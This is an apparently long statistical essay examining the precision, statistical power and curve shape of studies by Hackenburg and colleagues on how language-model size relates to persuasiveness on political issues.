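The effects of individual messages have a standard deviation of 3.42 points (95% interval 2.86 to 3.98). Sampling only 30 messages from a model therefore adds an error of 3.42/√30, or 0.6 points, to its measured effect. For the largest models, this is as large as the error from sampling 2,400 readers.

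A small model with 350 readers could have written a separate message for each reader, which would have cut this error to 0.2 points at almost no cost. This happens automatically in conversations, because the model writes new replies for each person.

The error estimate of 0.6 points is probably too low. The meta-regression treats a model's three messages on an issue as independent after accounting for model size and issue. But if Claude 3 Opus argues unusually well about foreign aid, all three of its messages on foreign aid share that advantage, so its 30 messages contain less information than 30 independent ones. If all the variation among messages were shared in this way, the error would be 3.42/√10, or 1.1 points.

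### Ten issues

People are easier to persuade on some issues than on others. The estimated standard deviation of the persuasive effect across issues is 2.32 points (interval 1.21 to 4.41). With ten issues, this adds an error of 0.7 points to each model's effect. The table puts the four sources of error together, in points, for estimates of how persuasive a model is on political issues in general.

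| Source of error | 14 smallest models | Six medium models | Four largest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Control group | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Messages | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Issues | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Total (square root of the summed squares) | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Doubling the number of participants would reduce the total for the largest models only from 1.2 to 1.1 points, and an unlimited number would reduce it only to 1.0.

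Comparisons between models are more precise than the total errors imply. Every model argued about the same ten issues, so an easy set of issues raises all their measured effects together. The remaining errors, from readers and messages, combine to about 1.7 points for a small model and 0.9 for a large one. The true variation between models is estimated at 0.98 points (interval 0.11 to 1.77). Among the smallest models, true differences would therefore account for only about a quarter of the variance around the fitted line, and noise for the rest. If these 14 models were all equally persuasive, their highest and lowest measured effects would still typically differ by almost 6 points.

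The choice of issues also affects the slope, because model size helps more on some issues than on others. The average slope is 2.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters, with a standard deviation across issues of 2.0 points (0.87 points per natural-log unit). If slopes are normally distributed, larger models would be less persuasive than smaller ones on about 7% of issues.

With ten issues, this variation alone gives the average slope a standard error of 0.87/√10, or 0.28 points per natural-log unit. The slope's total standard error is about 0.31, so most of the uncertainty in the published slope comes from having only ten issues. Adding people or models would not remove that uncertainty. The slope for those ten issues is known much more precisely.

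Dividing by √10 also assumes that the issues are a random sample, but the researchers chose issues on which earlier work had shown that people could be persuaded, and on which neither Democrats nor Republicans held extreme views on average. We can only guess what the slope would be on issues where most people have already made up their minds.

In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the variation in slopes may partly reflect the scale of measurement. Messages about affirmative action had small effects and gained little from model size, while messages about veterans' healthcare had large effects and gained more. Doubling a model's size might add 1 point on an easy issue and half a point on a hard one, which could be the same proportional gain.

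If gains were exactly proportional, though, the slope's standard deviation across issues would be about 0.5 per natural-log unit, not 0.87. An issue's slope would also correlate perfectly with its average effect, but the estimated correlation is 0.35. The interval for that correlation runs from −0.43 to 0.86, so ten issues are too few to say much about this either.

The conversation study covers 707 positions, but Hackenburg and colleagues used only ten of them in the conversations that compared all ten chat-tuned models. They added the other 697 later, mostly with large models, so this breadth improves the scaling curve less than one might expect. The meta-regression also uses one average effect per model in each experiment, so the interval around its slope doesn't account for slopes that differ between issues.

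The chat-tuned slope is 1.83 points per tenfold increase in compute, with an interval from 1.42 to 2.25. Suppose the slope varies across issues by about 69% of its average, as in the single-message study. Sampling only ten issues would then add an error of roughly 0.40 points, about twice the reported standard error, and widen the interval to roughly 0.9 to 2.7. The interval would still exclude zero, but a tenfold increase in compute could add anywhere from about one point to nearly three.

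### The shared control group

Errors in the shared control group mainly move the whole curve up or down. If the single-message control group happened to be 0.4 points less favourable to the policies than the population it was drawn from, every model would look 0.4 points more persuasive, and the slope would stay the same.

These errors cancel in comparisons between models, so treating the error bars on a graph as independent makes differences look less certain than they are. Each of the four largest models has a margin of error of about 1.4 points from participants alone. If these margins were independent, the margin for the difference between two of the models would be 2.0 points, but the correct figure is 1.7.

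Chance error in a control group can distort the estimated relationship between model size and persuasiveness if that group is the comparison for only the large models or only the small ones. This is another reason for the separate baselines in the conversation study's meta-regression.

### Measuring opinions beforehand

The conversation study's adjustment for people's earlier opinions reduces noise by an amount that depends on r, the correlation between opinions before and after:

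remaining variance = s² × (1 − r²).

The next table applies this to a model with 350 readers and a spread of 30 points. The last column gives the increase in participants that would have the same effect on precision.

| Correlation between opinions before and after | Remaining spread | Standard error | Equivalent increase in participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier measurement | 30 | 1.7 | None |
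| 0.5 | 26 | 1.4 | 1.3 times |
| 0.7 | 21 | 1.2 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 18 | 1.0 | 2.8 times |
| 0.9 | 13 | 0.7 | 5.3 times |

A correlation of 0.8 is plausible for the conversation study, where people answered the same three questions twice, minutes apart. The single-message study's adjustments for party, ideology and political knowledge remove less noise, because two moderate Democrats with the same political knowledge can still disagree about solitary confinement.

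The conversation study could therefore detect smaller differences. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the March 2025 version of GPT-4o beat GPT-4.5 by 1.25 points (p = 0.004). In the single-message study, a 1.25-point gap between the two commercial models would have been only about one and a half standard errors, even without counting the error from messages. Larger groups may explain part of the improvement.

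Asking people for their opinion both before and after a message may make them less likely to change it, because they may want to appear consistent. This would probably shrink every model's effect, which would lower the curve and could flatten it a little. The earlier measurement reduces the error from participants but not the errors from messages and issues, which then make up a larger share of the total.

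### People who drop out

People who leave before giving their final opinion can undo the balance that random assignment creates, especially if dropout differs between models. In the single-message study, dropout after assignment ranged from 0.23% to 2.17% across conditions. Pythia-70M had the highest rate, with eight people dropping out. Even if those eight would have scored 30 points lower than the other readers, the model's effect would change by only about 0.65 points, well within its standard error.

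Dropout was higher in the conversation study, between 1.7% and 3.5% depending on the experiment, and some evidence suggested that it differed between conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues repeated their analyses assuming that everyone who left had kept their earlier opinion, and the main results held. Under this assumption, if a model shifts the remaining participants by 8 points and 4% of participants drop out, its effect is about 7.7 points. A bias of about 0.3 points could matter when comparing two leading models with similar effects, but it is small compared with the difference of several points between the two ends of the curve.

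### Differences between studies

A model's measured effect also depends on which study measured it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09), so neither side had a clear advantage.

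The comparisons disagreed far more than chance would explain. I², the share of the variation among results that reflects true differences rather than sampling error, was 76%. That figure and the interval around the average imply that the true difference between AI and human persuaders varies across comparisons with a standard deviation of roughly 0.1. If opinions have a spread of 30 points on a 0–100 scale, that is about 3 points, about the same as the single-message study's gain from ten times the parameters. The conversion is rough because some studies measured something other than opinions.

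The studies differed widely. Some used single messages and others used conversations, on topics that included vaccination, politics and quiz questions. They measured outcomes ranging from support for a policy to ratings of how effective a message seemed. The human persuaders ranged from people paid to persuade to a government agency.

Hölbling and colleagues tested whether model generation, format and topic explained the disagreement. None of these was significant on its own. Including all three in one regression reduced I² to 36%, but the regression estimated six coefficients from 12 results, and the researchers warn of overfitting.

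One of those coefficients shows how comparing models from separate studies can mislead. It implies that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are 0.22 standard deviations more persuasive, relative to humans, than the newer GPT-4 models. All the older models' results come from single messages. The only single-message results for GPT-4 come from one study of health stories, and the only health results for the older models come from one study of pro-vaccination messages. The older models' apparent advantage therefore depends largely on comparing those two studies, which also measured different outcomes and recruited participants on different platforms.

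A scaling curve that took one model from each of many studies would have the same weakness. If studies differ by about 3 points for reasons unrelated to the model, an estimate with a reported standard error of 0.7 has a total error of about 3.1, and more participants would barely reduce it. The curve would also be biased if later studies tested larger models and used more persuasive formats, as the move from single messages to conversations suggests. Giving each study its own baseline removes these differences, but then a study with only one model contributes nothing to the slope unless it shares an anchor model with another study.

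## How many models does it take to detect a slope?

Even if researchers measured every model's persuasive effect perfectly, the slope would still be uncertain, because models of the same size differ in how persuasive they are. A model's point can lie off the line for two reasons: a true deviation, typically about τ points, and a measurement error, typically about s points (the standard error of its effect). For a study of k models,

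variance of the slope ≈ (τ² + s²) / (k × variance of log size).

The variance of log size is the average squared distance of the models' log sizes from their mean. More participants reduce only s, whereas more models or a wider range of sizes reduce the whole expression. Doubling the spread of log sizes reduces it as much as testing four times as many models.

The single-message study offers a check on the formula. Its 24 models have a standard deviation of 0.91 in the base-10 logarithm of parameter count, τ is 0.98, and s averages roughly 1.5. With these values, the formula gives a standard error for the slope of about 0.4 points per tenfold increase in parameters. The formula omits differences in slope between political issues, which add an error of about 0.64. Combined in quadrature, the two errors give 0.75, close to the 0.72 implied by the published interval.

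### A planning example

Power is the probability that a study detects a slope of a given size if it exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, note that this requires a true slope 2.8 standard errors from zero. An estimate has to reach 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and the true value has to be another 0.84 above that for 80% of estimates to get there. Solving for the number of models gives

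k ≈ 2.8² × (τ² + s²) / (slope² × variance of log size).

Suppose τ is 1 point, s is 0.7 points, and log size has a standard deviation of 0.7, as it does when models are spread evenly over a 270-fold range. Detecting a slope of 1 point per tenfold increase in size then takes 24 models. With unlimited participants, s would be zero, but the study would still need 16 models.

The next table varies the range of sizes and τ, keeping s at 0.7 and the slope at 1.

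| Range of sizes (standard deviation of log size) | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-fold (0.35) | 48 models | 96 | 176 |
| 270-fold (0.7) | 12 | 24 | 44 |
| 70,000-fold (1.4) | 3 | 6 | 11 |

The smallest model counts in the table are too low. Researchers have to estimate τ from the scatter around the line, and a few points give a poor estimate. A t-test, which accounts for this uncertainty, has only about 56% power with the six models in the bottom row and needs nine to reach 80%. The correction is small for the 24-model case, about two extra models.

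Uncertainty about τ is a bigger problem for planning. The single-message study's interval for τ runs from 0.11 to 1.77 points. In the example, detecting the slope would take 8 models at the low end of that interval and 58 at the high end.

Measuring a slope precisely takes more models than detecting it. In the same example, estimating the slope to within half a point either way takes about 47 models.

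A study could use fewer models by choosing only very small and very large ones. Putting half the models at each end of the range triples the variance of log size compared with spreading them evenly, so a third as many models would estimate the slope as precisely. But this design could not detect a bend in the trend between the two ends, and very small models may fail the task altogether.

### What the published intervals could have detected

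In the conversation study, the interval for the developer post-trained slope runs from −1.18 to 1.85, which implies a standard error of about 0.77. The minimum detectable slope, meaning the smallest slope such a study would detect 80% of the time, is therefore 2.8 × 0.77, or about 2.2 points. If the true slope were 1.59, the pooled estimate, the study would have had a power of about 54%.

For the chat-tuned models, the interval from 1.42 to 2.25 implies a standard error of 0.21 and a minimum detectable slope of 0.6. If the slope varies between issues as much as it did in the single-message study, the standard error rises to about 0.45 and the minimum detectable slope to about 1.3, which is still below the estimate of 1.83.

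These figures are approximate because the calculation treats Bayesian intervals, which describe the plausible values of the slope given the data, as if they described how estimates would vary over repeated studies. The standard deviations that Hackenburg and colleagues report for the two slopes, 0.76 and 0.21, agree with the figures above. The 54% is probably too high, however, because the regression fits a slope and three baselines to only ten developer estimates. A t-test under those conditions would have a power of about 40%.

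Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable positive association among developer post-trained models, but this is not evidence that none exists. The interval for this group's slope contains zero, but it also contains the pooled slope of 1.59 and, barely, the chat-tuned slope of 1.83. They say themselves that the effect of size is hard to assess in this group. To conclude that size makes no important difference, we would have to decide how small a slope is unimportant, say half a point, and then find an interval entirely below it.

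The developer slope is much less certain because its ten estimates are divided among three experiments, each with its own baseline, and most of the larger models appear only in the later experiments. The spread of model sizes looks similar in the two groups, with a standard deviation of about 1 in log compute, but comparing developer models only within experiments leaves about 55% of that spread, measured in squared distances. The chat-tuned comparison loses little this way, because the first experiment included all ten of its models.

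Developer post-trained models also scatter more, as expected when their post-training differs. Working backwards from the standard errors gives a τ of about 1.4 points for them and 0.5 for the chat-tuned models. The scatter of the individual estimates around the published lines suggests 1.3 and 0.7. With this much true variation among models, even unlimited participants would have reduced the developer slope's standard error only from 0.77 to about 0.72.

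A study restricted to the largest models would need more models to detect the same slope. Suppose it covers a 50-fold range of training compute, from 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶ operations, with τ at 1.4 and s at 0.5. It would need about 29 models to detect a slope of 1.59, which is more than either of the two large studies tested across all sizes, and about 72 to detect a slope of 1.

Removing models from the end of an existing study's size range similarly makes the slope estimate less precise. Dropping the four smallest models from the single-message study, to check the role of failed messages, would raise the model-related part of the slope's standard error from about 0.4 to 0.57, the same loss of precision as removing half the models at random.

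### Significant results from weak studies

A study with low power usually misses the effect, and when it does find one, the estimate tends to be too large. Among the developer post-trained models, a slope would have to be at least 1.5 points (1.96 × 0.77) in either direction to be significant. If the true slope were 0.5, a significant estimate would be at least three times the true value or have the wrong sign.

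Gelman and Carlin call the first problem a type M error (for magnitude) and the second a type S error (for sign). They define the exaggeration ratio as the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect, and the type S error rate as the share of significant estimates that have the wrong sign. Their example is a study reporting that 56% of the first-born children of very attractive parents were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. This 8-point difference was statistically significant, but most known influences change the sex ratio by about 1 point or less. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from a study of that size would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would, on average, be eight times as large as the true difference.

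The table below applies the same calculation to a study with a standard error of 0.77, like the one for developer post-trained models. The third column ignores the sign of the estimates.

| True slope | Power | Average significant estimate | Exaggeration ratio | Significant estimates with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6% | 1.8 | 9 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 1.9 | 3.7 | 5% |
| 1.0 | 25% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.2% |
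| 1.59 | 54% | 2.2 | 1.4 | Less than 0.1% |

The average significant estimate hardly depends on the true slope. If several teams each ran a study like this and we heard only about the significant results, we would think the slope was about 2 points whether it was really 0.2 or 1.59.

The published developer slope does not have this problem, because Hackenburg and colleagues reported it even though it was not significant. The chat-tuned slope also avoids it, because it is almost nine standard errors from zero.

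The difference between the two slopes is the most worrying result, because at 1.39 points with a standard error of 0.66 it only just reached significance. Gelman and Carlin insist that the assumed true effect come from outside the estimate being checked, because a noisy significant estimate is likely to be too large. There is little outside evidence here, and the nearest is the experiment with two sizes of Llama, where reward modelling reduced the gap between them by about 0.5 points per tenfold increase in compute. If heavy post-training really flattens the slope by 0.5 points, the comparison had a power of 12%, and a significant estimate from it would be about three times too large on average and have a 3% chance of the wrong sign. The direction of the difference is therefore fairly safe, but 1.39 could easily be a large overestimate.

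With only three models, even the sign of the slope is uncertain. For GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, a τ of 1.4 and an s of 0.5 give the slope a standard error of about 1.9 points. If the true slope were 1.59, the estimate would be negative about 20% of the time. This explains how replacing one version of GPT-4o with another could change the estimated slope from positive to negative.

Statisticians disagree about how useful these calculations are. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, writes that he recommends them to others but wouldn't typically use them himself, because he would rather not summarise results by significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised by this, given how forcefully the 2014 article recommends them. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that they are good for teaching but that better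 tools exist for designing and interpreting studies. One is the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that could be significant (the 1.5 points above). Another is testing against the smallest effect that would matter instead of zero.

The critique seems right in this case. We can calculate the critical effect size without guessing the true slope, and it gives most of the same warning. Testing against a minimum slope also makes the contrast between the two groups clearer. If we care only about slopes above 1 point, the chat-tuned slope meets that threshold because its interval starts at 1.42, but the developer slope could be above or below 1.

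### Repeated versions and related models

The formula counts every model as an independent draw, but related models may share part of their deviation from the line. If m models have deviations with a correlation of ρ, their average tells us as much as the average of

m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent models. Two versions of one model with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.3 models, and seven such versions as 1.75. The two versions of GPT-4o shifted opinion by amounts 3.15 points apart, which is more than two unrelated developer post-trained models typically differ, so for them the correlation may be low. One pair can't establish that.

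Testing the same model again adds even less, because its true deviation doesn't change. If τ is 1.4 and s is 0.5, measuring one model a second time reduces the variance of its point by only 6%. The ten developer estimates in the conversation study come from seven models, because the August 2024 version of GPT-4o appears in all three experiments and GPT-4.5 appears in two.

If the regression treated the ten as independent, a rough calculation suggests that this barely narrowed the published interval. GPT-4o was the largest developer post-trained model in the first experiment and among the smallest in the third. If it is unusually persuasive for its size, it raises the slope in the first experiment and lowers it in the third, so these errors partly cancel. GPT-4.5 was above the average size both times, so its errors add up, which roughly offsets the cancellation from GPT-4o.

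Using several sizes of one model family creates a different problem, because they share the family's strengths and weaknesses. For instance, the chat-tuned slope may be slightly too low because most of the larger models are from Llama, the weaker of the two families. Adding more sizes of Qwen1.5 and Llama in the same proportions would not reduce this error.

Giving each family its own baseline removes this confound but makes the slope estimate less precise. There is only about half as much variation in log compute within the two families as across all ten models, so with the same scatter the standard error would be about 40% larger.

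Neither approach helps if size matters more in some families than in others. Two families are too few to estimate how much slopes vary between families. If the standard deviation were 0.5 points, an illustrative figure, averaging two families would add a standard error of 0.5/√2, or 0.35. The chat-tuned interval would then widen to about 1.0 to 2.6 as an estimate for families in general. Two or three widely spaced sizes from each of eight developers would therefore be more informative than ten sizes from each of two.

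### Dividing participants among models

Suppose a study has N participants to divide equally among k models. Each model's error s grows as its share of the participants shrinks, and the formula becomes

variance of the slope ≈ τ² / (k × variance of log size) + σ² / (N × variance of log size),

where σ is the spread of individual opinions that remains after adjusting for earlier opinions. The second term depends on the total number of participants but not on how many models share them. Spreading the same people over more models therefore always makes the slope more precise, as long as the new models are independent and cover the same range of sizes.

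Here is what happens with 20,000 participants, a σ of 18 points, a τ of 1 and the 270-fold range of sizes.

| Models | Participants per model | Standard error of each effect | 95% margin on the difference between two models | Minimum detectable slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.4 | ±1.1 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.6 | ±1.6 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 500 | 0.8 | ±2.2 | 0.8 |

A study that aims to rank models should follow the first row, and one that aims to measure a slope should follow the last. The second study's graph would look less convincing because every point would have wide error bars, but its fitted line would be more reliable. In practice, the supply of models limits how many a study can include. Each open model also needs post-training and hosting, which costs money that could have been spent on participants.

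Studies need not divide participants equally among models. A model's influence on the slope grows with its distance from the average log size, so the best division for estimating a slope assigns participants in proportion to that distance. In the single-message study, this would have meant about 2,300 readers for Pythia-70M, 2,000 for each of the two commercial models and fewer than 20 for Yi-6B, whose log size is almost exactly average. That division is too extreme to use because it would leave the middle of the curve nearly empty, but the same principle supports giving more participants to models at both ends of the size range.

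Hackenburg and colleagues assigned more readers only to models at the upper end, which suits a comparison of the leading models. For an unweighted slope, the error due to readers is 0.28 points with their allocation, 0.24 with equal numbers of readers per model and 0.18 with the best allocation. The conversation study has a milder version of the same imbalance. In its first experiment, the estimated effect has a standard error of 0.31 for the largest Llama model and 0.64 for the smallest Qwen model, though the two are almost equally far from the average and affect the slope about equally.

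Better division would not have made either study precise enough to detect a slope. Once the differences between models, messages and issues are included, the standard error of the single-message slope is about 0.74 with the actual division and 0.71 with the best one.

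## Can the data tell a straight line from a ceiling or a sudden rise?

A slope averages over all the model sizes in a study, so quite different curves can have nearly the same slope. In this invented example, four curves match at both ends of the tested range but give different values for the next tenfold increase in size.

| Shape on a logarithmic axis | 1 billion parameters | 10 billion | 100 billion | 1,000 billion | Forecast for 10,000 billion |
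|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Levelling off | 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 8.5 |
| S-curve | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Upward bend | 2 | 3.5 | 5 | 8 | 11 |

Over the tested range, the other curves all stay within 1 point of the straight line, a gap smaller than the error on many of the measured effects.

S-curves are common for benchmark scores, which can't exceed 100%. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fitted them to the highest scores that models reach at each level of training compute. Curves fitted to older models also described newer ones well on four of six benchmarks. But in mathematics, the highest score at a given level of compute kept rising from one generation of models to the next, so a ceiling that fits existing models well can still rise when training methods improve.

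### How the two studies tested for a bend

In the single-message study, Hackenburg and colleagues added a squared term to the meta-regression:

effect = a + b × ln(parameters) + c × ln(parameters)² + error.

The curve flattens as models grow if c is negative and steepens if c is positive. Hackenburg and colleagues also tried a cubic term, which allows an S-shape. They report in the preprint that neither term significantly improved on the straight line.

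For the conversation study, they compared the line with a generalised additive model (GAM), a smooth curve that takes its shape from the data, with a penalty for wiggling too much. They judged the two by leave-one-out prediction. They set aside one AI model's estimated effect, fitted both curves to the rest, and calculated how probable each curve made the missing estimate. They repeated this for every estimate and added up the logarithms of the probabilities to get each curve's score.

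| Models | Estimates | Better predictor | Lead in score | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-tuned | 12 | GAM | 2.48 | 1.33 |
| Developer post-trained | 10 | Line | 1.21 | 0.46 |
| All | 22 | Line | 0.51 | 2.54 |

Hackenburg and colleagues kept the line in all three cases because the GAM was not significantly better. That rule is sensible for choosing a simple summary, but it doesn't show that the trend is straight. Among the chat-tuned models, where post-training is uniform and the slope is most trustworthy, the GAM's flexible curve predicted better. Its lead of 2.48, which is 1.9 standard errors from zero, means that it made the left-out estimates about 12 times as probable overall. If the rule had favoured the GAM unless the line was significantly better, they would have kept the GAM.

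This isn't strong evidence for a bend either. With 12 estimates, the standard error of the lead is rough. The Llama models with 8 and 405 billion parameters each appear twice, in different experiments, so setting aside one estimate leaves another for the same model in the data. That probably helps a flexible curve more than a line.

Among developer post-trained models, a straight line predicts better than a more flexible curve, but this is weak evidence that the true trend is straight. With ten widely scattered estimates, a flexible curve mostly fits the noise and predicts badly whatever the true shape.

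### Where the chat-tuned curve seems to flatten

The GAM may have done well because the published estimates for the ten chat-tuned models in the first experiment look like an S-curve. The effect rises from 1.24 points for Qwen1.5-0.5B to only 1.68 for Qwen1.5-1.8B, then jumps to 5.44 for Qwen1.5-7B. From there to Llama 405B it rises by another 3.26 points, although training compute grows more than 200-fold. The lower end of the curve may reflect small models failing the task.

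A squared term added to an unweighted line through these ten estimates has a coefficient of −0.27, with a standard error of 0.19. The slope of that curve falls from about 3.2 points per tenfold increase in compute at the smallest model to 1.2 at Llama 405B. But the coefficient is only 1.4 standard errors from zero, and part of the flattening may occur because most of the larger models are from Llama, the weaker of the two model families. With a separate baseline for each family, the coefficient shrinks to −0.19, about one standard error from zero.

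The three Llama models also show some flattening on their own. The slope is 2.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters between 8 and 70 billion, and 1.0 between 70 and 405 billion. The standard error of the difference between the two slopes is about 1.6 points, so chance could easily explain it.

### Why a bend is so much harder to detect than a slope

Suppose the curve is straight up to some size and then changes slope. To detect the change, we have to compare the slope above the bend with the slope below it, and each comes from only part of the data. A single straight line can also tilt to absorb much of the difference. If models are spread evenly along the logarithmic axis and f is the share of the range above the bend, then

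standard error of the change in slope = standard error of the overall slope / √(4 × f³ × (1 − f)³).

The table compares detecting a complete flattening with detecting the original slope. The numbers are the same for a slope that doubles.

| Position of the bend | Standard error compared with that of the slope | Models needed compared with detecting the slope |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the range | 4 times | 16 times |
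| Start of the top quarter | 6 times | 38 times |
| Start of the top tenth | 19 times | 340 times |

In the earlier planning example, 24 models were enough to detect a slope of 1 point. Detecting that the curve went flat halfway along the range would take about 380 models.

A ceiling or a sudden rise would be easier to detect in the conversation study than in this example, because the study's chat-tuned models cover a 5,000-fold range and have a steeper slope. Suppose the true curve follows the chat-tuned slope of 1.83 and then goes flat. The next table shows how visible this would be with the ten chat-tuned models of the first experiment, which typically deviate from a straight line by about 0.8 points.

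| Training compute at which the curve goes flat | Models beyond that point | Gap between line and curve at Llama 405B | Gap left after refitting the line | Probability of detecting the bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 3 | 2.9 points | 1.1 | 47% |
| 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 2 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 27% |
| 10²⁵ | 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 13% |

An analysis of the same ten models would detect the slope itself almost every time. The measured effect of Llama 405B has a standard error of only 0.31 points, so measurement error alone would not hide these gaps. But a real model can lie 0.8 points off the curve for reasons other than its size, so when only one model lies beyond the bend, a ceiling looks the same as an unusually unpersuasive model.

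These probabilities also assume that the researchers know where to look for a bend. If they try several positions and report the most convincing result, they will find false bends more than 5% of the time, so they need a stricter threshold. With five positions and the simplest correction, an estimate must be 2.58 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. Keeping 80% power then takes about 50% more models, or somewhat fewer if the correction accounts for the overlap between tests at neighbouring positions.

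An upward bend is equally hard to detect, so the studies can't rule out that persuasiveness starts to grow faster near the top of the tested range. A change beyond the largest tested model would not appear in the data.

### A real ceiling or different post-training?

The flatter slope of the developer post-trained models could come from differences in their post-training or from a real levelling off among the largest models. If size alone caused the flatter slope, chat-tuned models of the same size should level off too. The first experiment allows a small test of this because it included three models of each kind between about 1.3 × 10²⁴ and 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

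| Chat-tuned model | Persuasive effect | Developer post-trained model | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-72B | 6.26 | Qwen1.5-72B, Alibaba's chat version | 8.68 |
| Llama 70B | 7.95 | Qwen1.5-110B, Alibaba's chat version | 7.73 |
| Llama 405B | 8.70 | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.43 |

An unweighted line through the chat-tuned models rises by 1.7 points per tenfold increase in compute, while one through the developer post-trained models rises by 0.1. A ceiling that depended only on size could not produce this difference, so post-training probably explains some of the flatness. The difference is well beyond measurement error for these six models, but it is weak evidence about the two kinds of model in general, because its standard error is about 1.5 points when the usual variation between models is included.

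The study has only two models larger than Llama 405B, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, and their results conflict. GPT-4.5 beat the August version of GPT-4o by 3.0 points in the second experiment and 1.9 in the third. Both leads are larger than the 1.2 points that the pooled line predicts, which doesn't look like a ceiling. Grok-3, which is supposedly even larger, beat the same version by only 0.4. Different companies post-trained the two models, so neither result shows how size affects persuasiveness in this range. A cleaner test would apply the uniform chat-tuning to open models trained with well above 4 × 10²⁵ operations.

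### Bends that come from the scale of measurement

The outcome scale can also create a ceiling, since nobody can score above 100. Suppose a third of participants start at 30, a third at 60 and a third at 95, and four models of increasing size would move everyone up by 4, 8, 12 and 16 points if the scale had no upper limit. People who start at 95 can move up by only 5 points, so the measured average shifts are 4, 7, 9.7 and 12.3 points. The straight line becomes a curve that flattens, even though the larger models' arguments are no less effective.

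To limit this problem, Hackenburg and colleagues chose issues with moderate average opinions for the single-message study and for the ten-issue comparison of chat-tuned models. They chose the conversation study's other 697 positions for breadth and clarity. Even when the average opinion is moderate, some people can have little room to move. If opinions are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 30 points, about 9% of people start above 90.

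One result from the conversation study suggests that the end of the scale isn't yet limiting the measured effects much. Hackenburg and colleagues used machine learning to select the 500 conversations whose combination of model, prompt and training was predicted to be most persuasive. These shifted opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who initially disagreed, and so had more room to move, the shifts were 26.1 and 15.2 points. The best combinations were about 1.7 times as effective as the average in both comparisons. If the top of the scale were cutting off strong effects, the ratio should be clearly lower when everyone is included. The result also makes it unlikely that the 8 or 9 points many large models achieved was the most that people in this study could be moved.

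Recording only whether people support or oppose a policy can distort the curve much more. In this example, people start evenly spread between 35 and 45 on the scale, and anyone above 50 counts as a supporter. Each model is ten times larger than the last.

| Model | Average shift on the 0–100 scale | Share of people who become supporters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 points | 0% |
| 2 | 5 | 0% |
| 3 | 8 | 30% |
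| 4 | 11 | 60% |
| 5 | 14 | 90% |
| 6 | 17 | 100% |

Persuasiveness rises by 3 points each time, but the share of supporters stays at zero, rises suddenly and then hits a ceiling. The distortion is this strong because opinions are bunched just below the threshold. If they were instead normally distributed with an average of 45 and a standard deviation of 30 points, each 3-point shift would add about 4 percentage points of supporters, and the share would rise in an almost straight line.

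Chen and colleagues code attitudes as support or oppose in their headline figures. Every participant in their second wave began opposed to the position being argued, so a shift from strong to mild opposition counted as no change. Their full five-point scale records such shifts, so it is safer for judging the shape of a curve.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

An older argument about language models concerns the same problem. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models and appear suddenly once size or compute crosses a threshold (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the metric. If a test gives credit only for exactly correct answers, steady improvement doesn't raise the score until the answers are nearly right, and then the score rises sharply.

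*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest version. Let an underlying score rise in a straight line with the logarithm of size:

score = a × log(size) + b.

A test that records 1 if the score exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise will jump from 0 to 1 at a single model size, even if the score itself rises gradually. Recording each participant's opinion as either support or opposition creates the same kind of jump, and the average over participants is smooth only if their starting opinions are spread out.

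Later work found jumps that a change of metric doesn't remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two multiple-choice exams at successive points in their training. Performance began to improve only when the models' error in predicting text fell below a certain level, both in accuracy and in two continuous measures, including the probability assigned to the correct answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and his co-authors had themselves accepted that some jumps could be real.

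Statistical cut-offs can also hide jumps. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* gives the example of four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The criterion from Schaeffer et al. would not count this as emergence, although the last step is large.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that models of the same size, trained from different random starting points, fell into distinct groups of good and bad performers at adding numbers, even on a continuous measure. If persuasion depended on a skill like this, a jump between two models of neighbouring sizes could be due to chance in one training run rather than to the difference in size. The persuasion studies have only one training run of each model, so their data can't separate the two explanations.

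A continuous 0–100 outcome therefore removes one source of false jumps, but the next model may still depart from a smooth curve on that scale.

### From "log scaling law" to "diminishing returns"

In the preprint of the single-message study, Hackenburg and colleagues call their result a log scaling law and also claim that there is "an imminent ceiling" on the gains from size, although a logarithmic line has no ceiling. They put the ceiling at roughly 12 points. If their average effect of 5.77 points is the effect for a model with 6.2 billion parameters, the published line passes 12 points at about 870 billion parameters, less than three times the size they assumed for the two commercial models.

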